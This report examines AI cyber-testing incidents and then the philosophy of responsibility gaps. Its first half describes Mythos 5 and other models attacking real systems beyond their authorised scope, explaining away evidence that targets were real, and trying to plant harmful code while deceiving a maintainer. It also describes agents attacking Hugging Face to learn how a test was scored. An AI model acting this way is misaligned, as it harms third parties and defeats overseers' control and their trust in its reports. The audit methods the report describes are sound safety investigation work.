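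The added evidence may have changed the model's wording more than its belief, so its apparent indifference may not be real. At the end of these runs, the researchers asked whether its actions might affect real people or systems. When they pooled this experiment with one from a slightly earlier point, 17% of the answers acknowledged that they might, compared with 10% without the added evidence, and the difference could be due to chance. If the model mentioned the possibility of real effects but dismissed it, it had no new reason to stop.

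In another version, the researchers added a line stating that the model had reached a live machine on the public internet and not a replica. Mythos 5 then never went through with its original plan, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to carry it out. This result fits recklessness better than it fits a model that knew all along that the internet was real and didn't care. Mythos 5 had reason to doubt that it was in a simulation and sometimes expressed that doubt, but it stopped only when the researchers told it that the machine was real.

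The timing of a reminder also affected whether the model stopped. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but it stopped in 40% when it had taken three more turns since. Anthropic suspects that this tendency to continue also affected how the model interpreted new evidence, since each further step made the chosen course look more settled.

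A separate incident casts doubt on how far the reassuring result extends. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October, reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a stranger's open-source project and deceive the maintainer. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the model started the attack in 83% of replays, but in 13% when researchers added a warning about real people beforehand. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, and in just 5% when it had explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers.

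The institute's own investigation came to a similar conclusion. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 continued after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people with no connection to the test, and that it often acknowledged the harm when asked. A plain statement of fact had been enough to stop it from starting a course of action in September, but similar statements had little effect in October, when it was already well into one.

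Resampling also showed that the July account's most hopeful detail, that the internal research model backed off after recognising a real company, was weak evidence that newer models behave better. When researchers restarted the model from the moment it recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, though it might have stopped later because it would have had many more chances. Its behaviour did follow its beliefs more closely than Mythos 5's did. It backed off every time the researchers wrote into its reasoning that the target was real, and never when they wrote that the internet was simulated.

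These replays also have limits. They keep everything the model had done up to the chosen point, so some of the misbehaviour may just continue what was already in the record. In the longer replays, another Claude model made up the outside systems' responses, and AI graders judged the results.

Anthropic tried to avoid the first of these problems by building similar exercises from scratch. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every harmful run, the model had correctly described the environment, or at least the people in it, as fake. A simulated test can show that a model is willing to do harm when it calls its surroundings fake, but it's hard to tell from such a test whether the model is making a correct observation or a convenient excuse.

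### Reading the activations

The fourth method was to look inside the model for beliefs it had not expressed. Anthropic used NLAs, which turn activations into text, and a simpler tool that measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word.

Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the NLA descriptions indicated that something was real, although nothing in the nearby text did. The simpler tool found traces of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

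Neither figure is strong evidence of a hidden belief. The difference between 11.6% and 8.2% is small, and the 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often NLA descriptions use the word "real" when there is no question of whether something is real. The word is also ambiguous, since the "real" payment page in one description could be a page that belonged to a real company or only one that had loaded properly. NLA descriptions also sometimes contain made-up details.

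The researchers also applied NLAs to answers in which Mythos 5 had told them that its actions were harmless. In 4% of these, the descriptions consistently suggested rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic says this phrase may merely describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation, and it was going to continue. The company says the activation evidence is inconclusive on its own and only weakly suggests that Mythos 5's statements differed from its internal state.

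Anthropic says that in practice it trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them. This is surprising, because the same document retracts a conclusion drawn from the chain of thought. The resampling results seem more informative here, at least where they compare what the model did under different conditions. Grading errors are likely to affect both sides of such a comparison, and a model can't improve its result by describing itself favourably.

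### A mistake about permission

Opus 4.7, by contrast, wrote that it had found a real website with real users. When researchers asked during the attack whether the target was a real company, it answered yes 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it had authorisation. It usually explained that the company had probably made an arrangement with the exercise's organisers, since the site was reachable from the exercise network and had the right name.

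The researchers tested this explanation by adding different kinds of evidence at the point where the model found the site. The table gives the share of runs in which the model then did anything to the real company's systems. "Went further" means changing data, scanning the systems or trying to bypass access controls.

| What researchers added | Only read data | Went further | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
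| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 50% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real had almost no effect on Opus 4.7's behaviour, as one would expect if the model already believed it was real, while evidence about permission had a large effect. These results match the reasons Opus 4.7 gave, which is a much better basis for believing those reasons than its statements alone.

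The model's belief was still careless. In replays, it questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of runs. When researchers asked who had authorised it to attack a real company's system, it said every time that nobody had. The question strongly hinted at the right answer, so these replies show that the model could have worked out that it was in the wrong from the information it had, but don't prove that it had known this.

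In a fourth incident that Anthropic disclosed in September, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had similar beliefs. It never called the environment simulated, but in 87% of its reasoning it described its targets as part of the exercise, and it never checked whether it had permission to attack them.

### Faults in the test and faults in the training

If the models sincerely and reasonably believed that they were in a simulation, most of the responsibility lies with the people who arranged the tests. Irregular, Anthropic's contractor, provided an environment with an open connection, and neither company checked it properly. Anthropic shares that responsibility because it wrote the prompt that wrongly told the models they were offline, and it failed to say which systems they could attack.

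If Mythos 5 explained away good evidence because it was aiming to finish the task, then its training, which Anthropic controlled, was also a cause. The September reassessment singles out Anthropic's choice between two versions of the model. The first was trained on tasks intended to teach it where to stop, including impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. The second was trained without these tasks and was penalised for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic released the second version, which employees found much more usable, although it did slightly worse on alignment tests, by a margin within the usual variation.

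The company is now reasonably confident that leaving those tasks out was a mistake and that it probably contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of those tasks scored about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. A model did the scoring on 12 simulated scenarios, so the exact numbers don't mean much, but the difference is in the expected direction.

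That decision doesn't fully explain the incident, and Anthropic found no single root cause. Milder kinds of biased reasoning appeared in training but didn't become more common over time, so the training probably wasn't rewarding them consistently. Another possible cause is that many training tasks take place on imitation websites. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that the site was fake, which was true in training. A model with this experience may lean towards concluding that a site is fake whenever it is unsure.

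This reading of Opus 4.7 shifts some responsibility back to the test's design. The model was wrong about whether it had permission, and the test made that mistake easier. The prompt set no boundaries, and Irregular had given the fictional target nearly the same name as a real company. The model should still have asked, and Anthropic was responsible for teaching it to ask.

In the two remaining incidents, the tests gave the models no good way to stop. The internal research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, which left the model with an impossible task. When the researchers replayed that moment and told the model it could give up without penalty, it always gave up within four turns. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's own harness prevented it. Neither Irregular's open connection nor the model's training explains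 that failure.

More than one of these causes can apply. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed, and also that Claude should behave properly when a seal fails. Its new rules for outside testers address both points. Testers must check that an exercise is solvable, and must write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. A false claim gives the model a reason to disbelieve what it sees, while an instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured. The change should also make future investigations easier, because a mistake about whether it was online wouldn't excuse a model for disobeying a clear instruction.

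### What outsiders could check

In both accounts, Anthropic was judging its own models, its own tests and a contractor it had hired. In September it put more of the blame on its own training than it had in July, which counts in its favour, but outsiders could check very little of either account.

US Representative Greg Casar and 21 other members of Congress raised this problem before Anthropic changed its view. In a letter of August 10 (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), they pointed out that the published support for the July account seemed to consist of the models' written reasoning, and they cited Anthropic's own research on hints that models leave out of their reasoning. They asked whether the company had examined activations or re-run the models with changed evidence and, if not, why the transcripts alone were enough. They also requested the logs and asked why Irregular had not detected the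 incidents and whether Anthropic had helped design or review Irregular's monitoring.

Anthropic replied on August 24. In a second letter on September 2, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because the company had not released the logs or fully answered most of the questions. The reply mentioned follow-up experiments but gave very little information about their results. It also repeated that Mythos 5 had recognised the danger and then talked itself out of it. Casar wrote that the question about other evidence was meant to get Anthropic to rule out exactly this possibility.

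The criticism was sound, and the September 9 reassessment largely confirmed it. A week after the second letter, Anthropic published the results of its experiments and a transcript of the Mythos 5 incident. There isn't enough reason to credit Casar with the change, since Anthropic had said in August that the experiments were under way. Some of the letters' other questions are about what people knew, such as whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity before July 23, and analyzing a model can't answer them.

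Anthropic also engaged METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that the first agreement ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR was to have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who could share confidential information with it. By early December 2026, METR had apparently published no findings about the incidents.

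METR had published other work on Anthropic that is easy to confuse with the investigation of the hacking incidents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on a report by Anthropic, which had the right to veto or redact their review but made no redactions. In November METR published a longer study of how AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes that study as separate from the investigation.

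The November study shows that an investigator can have good access and still be unable to share much of what it learns. METR said that it had unprecedented access to internal data, but that Anthropic's redactions limited how it could present its more detailed estimates. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work, but defended them as a way to protect commercially sensitive information that could also help other companies go faster. That defence is weaker when the investigation concerns harm to third parties, because they have a stronger claim to know what happened to them.

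The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, as well as read documents. Anthropic's own reassessment supports this request. An investigator with only the Mythos 5 transcript could have read the chain of thought, but could not have changed the evidence in the transcript and rerun the model, or learned about the version that Anthropic decided not to release.

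### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

The incident that prompted METR's request began in July 2026, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents built on its models to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 began exchanging messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

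Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Their findings left little doubt about what the agents knew. The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and the investigators saw no case where an agent concluded that it was allowed. That left the question of why the agents carried out the attack.

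Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. The press had first reported OpenAI's disclosure with the more obvious explanation, that the agents wanted to steal the solutions. The researchers had AI systems read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and label the reasons each one gave. The systems labelled 97 agents as wanting access to the scoring program or information about it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts. They also chose a main motive for each agent, which was the scoring for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%.

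Those figures alone would be weak evidence for the conclusion, because most agents had both motives, and the investigators say the two were often hard to tell apart. The investigators also did not have time to check the labels carefully. The agents' situation is better evidence. Many had exercises that could not be solved in the required way, and had already found another way to produce the answers. They held back because they believed the scorer would also check how they got the answers. Information about the scorer might have helped them with that problem, which stolen answers would not have solved.

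As far as the investigators could tell, the scorer made no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had. Like Mythos 5, they acted on a false belief about their test. But if Mythos 5's belief was sincere, it thought nobody was getting hurt. The agents' belief was no excuse, because they were wrong only about what they stood to gain.

The motive affects what OpenAI should fix. If the agents wanted only the solutions, storing them more securely would have removed most of the temptation. If they wanted to satisfy a scorer on tasks they couldn't honestly complete, the impossible tasks were a large part of the problem, and perhaps so was the training that made them care so much about a passing score. Wijk and colleagues could not investigate the second possibility, because the agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI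 also redacted some details of how it had trained the main model involved.

Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Some of the records were unreliable. That was too much to read in the time, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The model made errors that went unnoticed for a while, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been running on the same model. The investigators found no sign that it lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

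The investigators also could not run the main model, so they had to rely on its chain of thought. The same kind of evidence had misled Anthropic in July, although these agents were at least writing things that counted against them. With access to the model, the investigators could have returned to the point where an agent joined the attack, told it that nobody would check how it got its answer, and seen whether it still took an interest in Hugging Face.

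## What responsibility requires, and which parts of it opacity removes

When investigators establish what a system was aiming at, they still have to work out which people are responsible for the harm, and "responsible" has several meanings. In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) imagine a radiologist who suspects that a patient's tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than the radiologist's classifies it as benign with high confidence. The radiologist, who has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies because treatment comes too late.

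People will want to know whether anybody deserves blame. Someone is blameworthy, or culpable, only if they did wrong and have no adequate excuse. The family may also want somebody to explain and justify the decision, which is a matter of accountability. They may seek compensation from whoever is liable, and the law sometimes makes people liable who did nothing wrong. Somebody also has a duty to prevent similar deaths, which philosophers call active responsibility. This duty applies before anything goes wrong as well as afterwards. The radiologist might owe the family an explanation without being blameworthy, and the hospital might have to pay although nobody there was careless.

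Most accounts of blameworthiness include a knowledge condition and a control condition. The first requires that a person knew, or should have known, what they were bringing about. The second requires that they were able to affect whether it happened. People who are at fault for their own ignorance or helplessness can't use it as an excuse. A driver who is too drunk to brake in time lacks control at that moment, but is to blame for having lost it.

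Whether someone meets the knowledge condition can depend on how one describes the act. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) describe a person who flips a light switch and, through an unforeseeable combination of circumstances, electrocutes a neighbour. The person knew they were turning on the light but couldn't have known they were electrocuting anyone, so they are responsible only for turning on the light. The radiologist's case is less clear, because the radiologist suspected cancer but also had good evidence that the system's judgement was more reliable.

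### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how people normally divide responsibility for machines. The manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, and this gives the operator control over it. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle in the usual way is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

Matthias thinks this arrangement fails for machines that learn, because the manufacturer can't specify in advance what they will do. One example is a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted the delay, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. Another example is a robot dog that learns to save its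 battery by galloping, then runs into a child.

The argument has six steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over it.
2. Nobody can look inside a neural network and see what it has learned. People can only test it and draw conclusions from its behaviour. (This premise depends on opacity.)
3. Some machines keep learning while in use, so they may stop behaving as they did in tests. (This depends on learning.)
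4. Some machines act too quickly or too far away for anyone to supervise them, or have information that their operators lack. (This depends on autonomy.)
5. Some machines therefore do harm that neither the manufacturer nor the operator could have predicted or prevented.
6. It would therefore be unjust to hold anybody responsible for that harm.

Matthias adds that people can't avoid the gap by giving up such machines, because society needs them and simpler ones can't do the same jobs.

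Removing opacity would leave the third and fourth premises in place. Engineers might understand the lifts' learning rule perfectly and still not foresee how a week-long conference on one floor would change the lifts' behaviour. A system can also be unpredictable without learning during use. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so the third premise applies to it less directly than to Matthias's lifts. But *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reports that some researchers attribute the difficulty of predicting algorithms to opacity or complexity, whether or not the algorithms are still learning.

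The second premise is also less true than it was in 2004. Researchers can now examine a network's activations to find some of what it has learned, though they often do so only after noticing something odd.

Opacity mainly affects the knowledge condition, but it also weakens control indirectly. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* points out, in discussing cancer diagnosis, that people who don't know how a system reached its output may not know how to prevent or correct a mistake. A doctor can always reject the system's advice, but may have no good grounds for deciding when to.

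### Four gaps with different causes

Matthias was writing mainly about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI can also create gaps in moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Moral accountability is the everyday expectation that people can answer when others ask why they did something. Public accountability is the duty of officials to justify their conduct to a forum that can question and judge them.

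| Gap | Main causes | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability: nobody is to blame for a wrong | People can't predict or control the system, and many people each contributed a little to the harm | Ensure that at least one person understands the system's limits and is able and prepared to answer for what it does |
| Moral accountability: people can't explain their own decisions | Opaque systems, trade secrecy and long chains of decisions | Ensure that users, such as doctors, understand the system and their own role well enough to explain what they decided |
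| Public accountability: officials can't answer to the public | Discretion passes to programmers, data analysts and private contractors, whose work the public can't easily examine | Keep officials, and not only technical experts, able and motivated to justify their agency's decisions |
| Active responsibility: people don't act to prevent harm | Engineers, managers and users don't recognise the duty, or lack the training or motivation to fulfil it | Map who is involved and what each of them owes to others, then provide the training and incentives |

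The remedies come from a theory of "meaningful human control", which has two requirements. The people, machines and rules involved must together respond to the reasons of the relevant people, and somebody in the chain of design and use must have the knowledge and moral awareness to answer for the result. The second requirement is hard to meet. In a car company, for instance, the managers may understand the risks but not care enough about them, while the drivers care but lack the skills to prevent an accident.

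Opacity contributes to the first three gaps but doesn't fully explain any of them. It has little to do with the fourth, since a manager who thinks only about a product's technical benefits would neglect its dangers even if everyone understood how it worked.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci conclude that making algorithms explainable is neither sufficient nor necessary for closing the responsibility gaps. It isn't sufficient because an explanation may reach only a few experts, and only after the harm. It isn't always necessary because people can be to blame for using a system they know is unpredictable. A military commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission is to blame if it unlawfully kills civilians, even if nobody can explain why it targeted them.

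### Blaming the choice to deploy

The commander's case suggests a reply to Matthias. Even if nobody could have foreseen a particular harm, somebody chose to use a system they knew they couldn't predict. *Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024) attributes this reply to the philosophers Himmelreich and Johnson. People already think this way about dogs. An owner may not know when or whom a dangerous dog will bite, but is still answerable for letting it run loose.

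Baum and colleagues answer that blame for deployment is only indirect, and that sometimes nobody deserves even that. A thoroughly tested system can fail because of an unusual combination of circumstances. Its developers may be unable to test it for bias against gay applicants because their data doesn't record sexual orientation. Or the system may be the best anyone could build. A hiring system much less biased than any human manager would still treat some applicants unfairly, but a company that chose it because it was less biased wouldn't have done anything wrong.

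The reply therefore works only when the decision to deploy was careless. To judge whether it was, people need to consider what kinds of harm the deployer could have foreseen and how likely they were. Matthias dismisses statistics on this point, because knowing that 97% of lifts perform almost optimally doesn't guarantee that a lift won't make a mistake. That is a fair answer to the question of who is to blame for one executive's wait, but people need the error rate to judge whether installing the lifts was reckless.

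*Mele's Digital Zygote* (Søgaard and Stamatiou, 2025) gives a more serious example. A spam filter blocks an email saying that a child has tested positive for HIV, the parents don't start treatment, and the child dies. Although no developer could have foreseen that the filter would block this email, any developer could have foreseen that it would sometimes block important ones, including medical results.

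Under the usual rule, as Søgaard and Stamatiou state it, people aren't liable for a type of harm that doesn't foreseeably result from their carelessness. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, a 1928 New York case, a railway guard helping a passenger onto a train knocked a package from the passenger's arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded. The blast knocked over some scales a considerable distance away, which injured a woman. The majority of the judges rejected her claim, but a minority thought that careless people should be liable for all the consequences of what they do, foreseeable or not.

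They argue that this rule can't work for neural networks. Training starts from random weights, uses randomly chosen batches of data, and ends at one of a vast number of possible solutions. The data the network receives in use then changes over time. They infer that developers can't separate foreseeable outputs from unforeseeable ones, so they must be responsible for all of them or none.

That doesn't follow. Two spam filters trained from different random starting points may block different emails but still make mistakes at a similar rate, which their developers can measure. Søgaard and Stamatiou also count an event as foreseeable only if most people would give it a high probability, which is too strict. A drunk driver will probably get home safely, but a crash is still foreseeable.

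Foreseeing the kind of harm is therefore enough to make careless deployment blameworthy and to create a duty to take precautions. Before its hacking exercises, Anthropic had reason enough to check that Mythos 5 had no internet access, because a model instructed to break into computers might damage real ones if it were online. Anthropic didn't need to foresee that the model would publish a harmful package on PyPI.

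The particular harm must have been foreseeable when the accusation is specific, for example that a doctor knowingly left this patient's cancer untreated or that a manager discriminated against this applicant. Accountability doesn't require the harm to have been foreseeable. Vallor and Vierkant imagine someone who borrows a friend's car, parks it safely and then sees another car hit it. The borrower did nothing wrong but still owes the friend an account of what happened, and probably help with the police report. Whether liability requires foreseeability depends on the legal rule.

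### Whether anything is missing

Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises a dilemma that Daniel Tigard put forward in 2021. If some person is responsible for what a machine did, there is no gap. If no person is responsible and the machine can't be either, then nobody is a fitting target for blame, and it is a mistake to demand one.

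Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp reached a similar conclusion in 2023, arguing that harm from autonomous machines is either blameless or the indirect fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators. They see the real problem as a "control gap", which exists when a machine is riskier than it ought to be. Peter Königs asked in 2022 when responsibility gaps are supposed to occur and why anyone should worry about them. As Søgaard and Stamatiou explain, Königs allows for a gap only where the harm didn't result from carelessness or malice, which excludes many of the cases people find most troubling. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the AI gap is really one of two older problems, either harm to which many people contributed or the question of whether groups can be responsible.

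The logic of Tigard's dilemma is hard to fault. But people who worry about a gap may think it is bad for an organisation to make important decisions in a way that leaves nobody responsible, especially if it could have arranged things differently. They can think this without believing that some innocent person deserves blame.

Baum and colleagues give two reasons for thinking so. First, people who expect blame for a bad decision have an incentive to take more care. This reason isn't decisive, because fines or the loss of a licence could have the same effect without anyone being personally to blame. The second reason is justice. Suppose an automated hiring system ranks an applicant called April last because she is a Black woman, while a natural disaster harms someone called Berta, who has nobody to blame. If nobody is responsible for what happened to April, she is morally in the same position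 as Berta. That seems wrong, because many people helped to build and use the system that harmed April. She could reasonably want one of them to admit the wrong and apologise.

The deniers can rightly reply that wanting somebody to blame doesn't make anybody blameworthy, and this is a good reason not to pick a scapegoat afterwards. But it doesn't settle whether the company should have given a person the knowledge and authority to make the decision responsibly. Baum and colleagues' argument from justice has some force on that question.

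In 2016, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller defended a more moderate position using a comparison with bridges, which sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable. People accept this if engineers have made the risk as low as is technically feasible and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but they object that bridges have settled standards of reasonable care, while the standards for AI are still disputed. They also don't want engineers alone to decide how safe is safe enough. Opacity weakens the comparison further, because a system's designers may not know that it is treating some people unfairly.

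Baum and colleagues also accept some responsibility gaps. If self-driving cars became clearly safer than human drivers, and emergencies left no time to hand over control, it could be right to let the cars drive even if nobody was responsible for the remaining accidents. Film recommendations matter too little to need a responsible person for each one. Da Silva (2024), in *When to fill responsibility gaps*, proposes several conditions for filling a gap, including that the harm is more than trivial, that there are reasons to call on a particular person to address it, and that nothing else would do the same good. By conditions like these, April's case deserves more attention than most.

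### People are opaque too

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics expect more transparency from algorithms than people can provide about their own decisions. Tigard makes a related point about responsibility, which is that people with unconscious biases often can't give the real reasons for what they did, but others still demand answers from them. Vallor and Vierkant describe a doctor who misses a diagnosis and doesn't know why, even in hindsight, but is still responsible. Søgaard and Stamatiou go further, arguing that people are more opaque than neural networks because a developer can at least print out everything that happens in a network.

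These cases show that people can be responsible for decisions they can't explain. But the doctor who can't explain the missed diagnosis made the judgement personally, and can apologise, review the case and take more care next time. When a machine makes the judgement, somebody else has to answer for it, and that person may have had no way to check it.

The comparison also works better for explanations than for blame. If Zerilli and colleagues are right, it is unreasonable to demand a full account of a network's workings when people accept a doctor's main reasons. But a doctor who gets neither a full account nor the main reasons from a diagnostic system may still be less able to judge its advice than a doctor who can question a colleague.

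### A manager who disagrees with the system

One way to ensure that someone is responsible is to have a person make the final decision while the system only advises. Baum and colleagues favour this in many high-stakes cases, but they argue that it isn't enough if the person can't see the system's reasons.

Suppose that Herbert, a human resources manager, makes the final decision about April's application. The system recommends rejecting her because it is biased against Black women. Herbert doesn't know this, and he has good reason to trust the system because it is accredited. If he follows its advice, he knows that he is rejecting April but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her, so he is not to blame for discrimination.

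Baum and colleagues then suppose that Herbert has read the ten leading applications himself and put April among the best three, but the system's top three doesn't include her. She has more relevant experience than most of the others, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and experience of working abroad. These are good reasons to consider her but not conclusive ones.

Herbert can think of two explanations. The system may be faulty or biased, in which case he should trust his own judgement. Or it may have detected something he missed. For example, people with April's combination of strengths may tend to leave quickly for better jobs, in which case those strengths would count against her.

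He can't tell which explanation is right. If he drops April, he may wrong her, and if he keeps her, he may make a worse choice for the company. Baum and colleagues conclude that either decision would be arbitrary. Even if Herbert wanted to damage the company by hiring somebody unsuitable, he wouldn't know which choice would do that. He therefore lacks the knowledge he would need to be directly responsible for the decision.

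The system's advice changes nothing when it agrees with Herbert. It could be most useful when it disagrees with him and his own reasons are inconclusive, but he has no sound way to use it then.

Knowing the system's reasons would help Herbert. If it had relied heavily on April's hobbies and postcode, he might suspect that these were proxies for her race, and could check how it had rated similar candidates from other areas. If it had relied on the pattern of people leaving early, he could weigh that against her strengths.

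Baum and colleagues accept that Herbert can sometimes follow whichever of them has been right more often. But the two records may be equally good, or nobody may know what they are. A company can't easily find out whether it hired the best applicant, since it never sees how the others would have done.

Even so, they probably portray Herbert as more helpless than he is. He could interview April and ask about her plans, have a colleague read the applications, or tell the company that he can't use advice without reasons. People regularly act on expert advice they can't fully check, and they are responsible for how they go about it. If Herbert has time to look further and doesn't, he can be to blame for that, though still not for discrimination. If the company gives him two minutes per decision, more of the blame belongs to whoever set that limit.

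The explanation would also have to be faithful. Baum and colleagues specify that it should name information the system actually used. This is hard to guarantee because models can follow a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. If the system gave respectable reasons for a biased recommendation, Herbert would be no better informed and might be more likely to accept it.

### Taking responsibility without being to blame

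Lang and colleagues think their imaginary radiologist may have been right to defer to the system. They describe a real mammogram system that reduced missed cancers by 9.4% and false alarms by 5.7% compared with US radiologists. The system also missed a cancer that all six radiologists in a test had found. A doctor who follows such a system may therefore serve patients better overall but still fail a patient whose cancer an unaided doctor would have found.

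If nobody is to blame for such a death, Lang and colleagues propose that the people involved voluntarily take on and share responsibility for it. Clinicians and hospitals would explain decisions to patients and answer for past harm. The radiologist would apologise for giving the patient a false sense of security, and the hospital might help cover the family's losses even if it didn't consider the mistake malpractice. Developers would be responsible for anticipating errors and correcting the system afterwards.

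They justify this by pointing to a choice everyone involved made. Developers built an opaque system, and hospitals bought it, knowing they would sometimes be unable to explain or predict its mistakes. Without it, they would have had to accept the errors and biases of human doctors. Choosing the system may have been right, but its foreseeable drawbacks still result from their choice.

Lang and colleagues also say that taking responsibility in this situation is especially praiseworthy, while refusing is wrong but not blameworthy. They borrow this idea from the philosopher Shlomo Cohen, who calls it "forced supererogation" (supererogatory acts are good acts beyond what duty requires). The idea is hard to accept here, because a hospital that knows it would be wrong to turn the family away, and could easily help them, seems blameworthy if it refuses.

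A simpler view is that duties to explain, compensate and correct can come with a role and don't depend on blame, like the duties of the person who borrowed the car. On this view, the proposal is a sensible way to fill gaps in accountability and active responsibility, but it doesn't fill the gap in culpability. April wanted somebody to admit discriminating against her, and an apology from a manager who hadn't knowingly done so would give her only part of that.

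Developers may also find it hard to do their share. Lang and colleagues say that nobody can determine why an opaque system misdiagnosed a patient, and expect developers to improve it gradually by retraining. This is too pessimistic as a general claim, since researchers did find the faulty training examples that led an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to answer in the wrong language. But developers can't count on finding the cause every time, which makes a promise to correct errors worth less.

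### Who feels the consequences

Vallor and Vierkant think the whole debate has focused on the wrong conditions for responsibility, knowledge and control. They call these a "red herring" because people often lack both and still hold each other responsible. Some of their evidence comes from experiments in which images or words affected people's decisions without being consciously noticed. They acknowledge that researchers dispute how well such findings replicate, but their argument doesn't depend on these experiments, since most people have made a mistake they couldn't explain.

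They ask instead what holding people responsible is for. Drawing on the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, they answer that it helps people become more responsible. On this view, being responsible is a skill that needs practice and feedback, like mountain biking. Anger from somebody they have harmed can teach people to be more careful, but only if they can feel shame or remorse, or have something to lose, such as a job or other people's trust.

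Vallor and Vierkant compare two mistaken diagnoses that each leave a patient permanently disabled. In the first, a clinician made the diagnosis and has to face the patient, with a reputation and perhaps a career at stake. In the second, the patient uploaded test results to an automated system, and the only medical professional involved occasionally checks samples of its output. The machine can't feel the patient's anger, and the professional may never hear of it. Vallor and Vierkant call this a vulnerability gap, because the people harmed by the system are vulnerable to it, but nobody behind it is vulnerable to them as the clinician is.

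Unlike the knowledge and control conditions, this explains why the patient might still feel that nobody had answered for the second mistake, even if the company published a complete explanation of it. It also gives a reason to keep a person in contact with patients even where an automated system is more accurate.

But calling knowledge and control a red herring goes too far. If blame is meant to improve future conduct, the people blamed need to know what to change. A clinician can go back to the test results and learn what to look for, while a developer who can't tell why the system failed may respond to the same anger with a change that doesn't help. Control matters for the same reason. Vallor and Vierkant themselves say that not just anyone can be made to answer for a harm. Making the professional who checks the samples face the disabled patient would do little to protect the next patient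 if that professional had no say over how many cases to check or whether to keep using the system.

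## How blame shifts among developers, operators and users

After an automated system does harm, people often blame whoever was closest to it and overlook those who decided how it would work. Sometimes they can't find anyone to blame. In 1996, long before most organisations used machine learning, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, examines what machine learning adds to each barrier.

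### Four barriers to accountability

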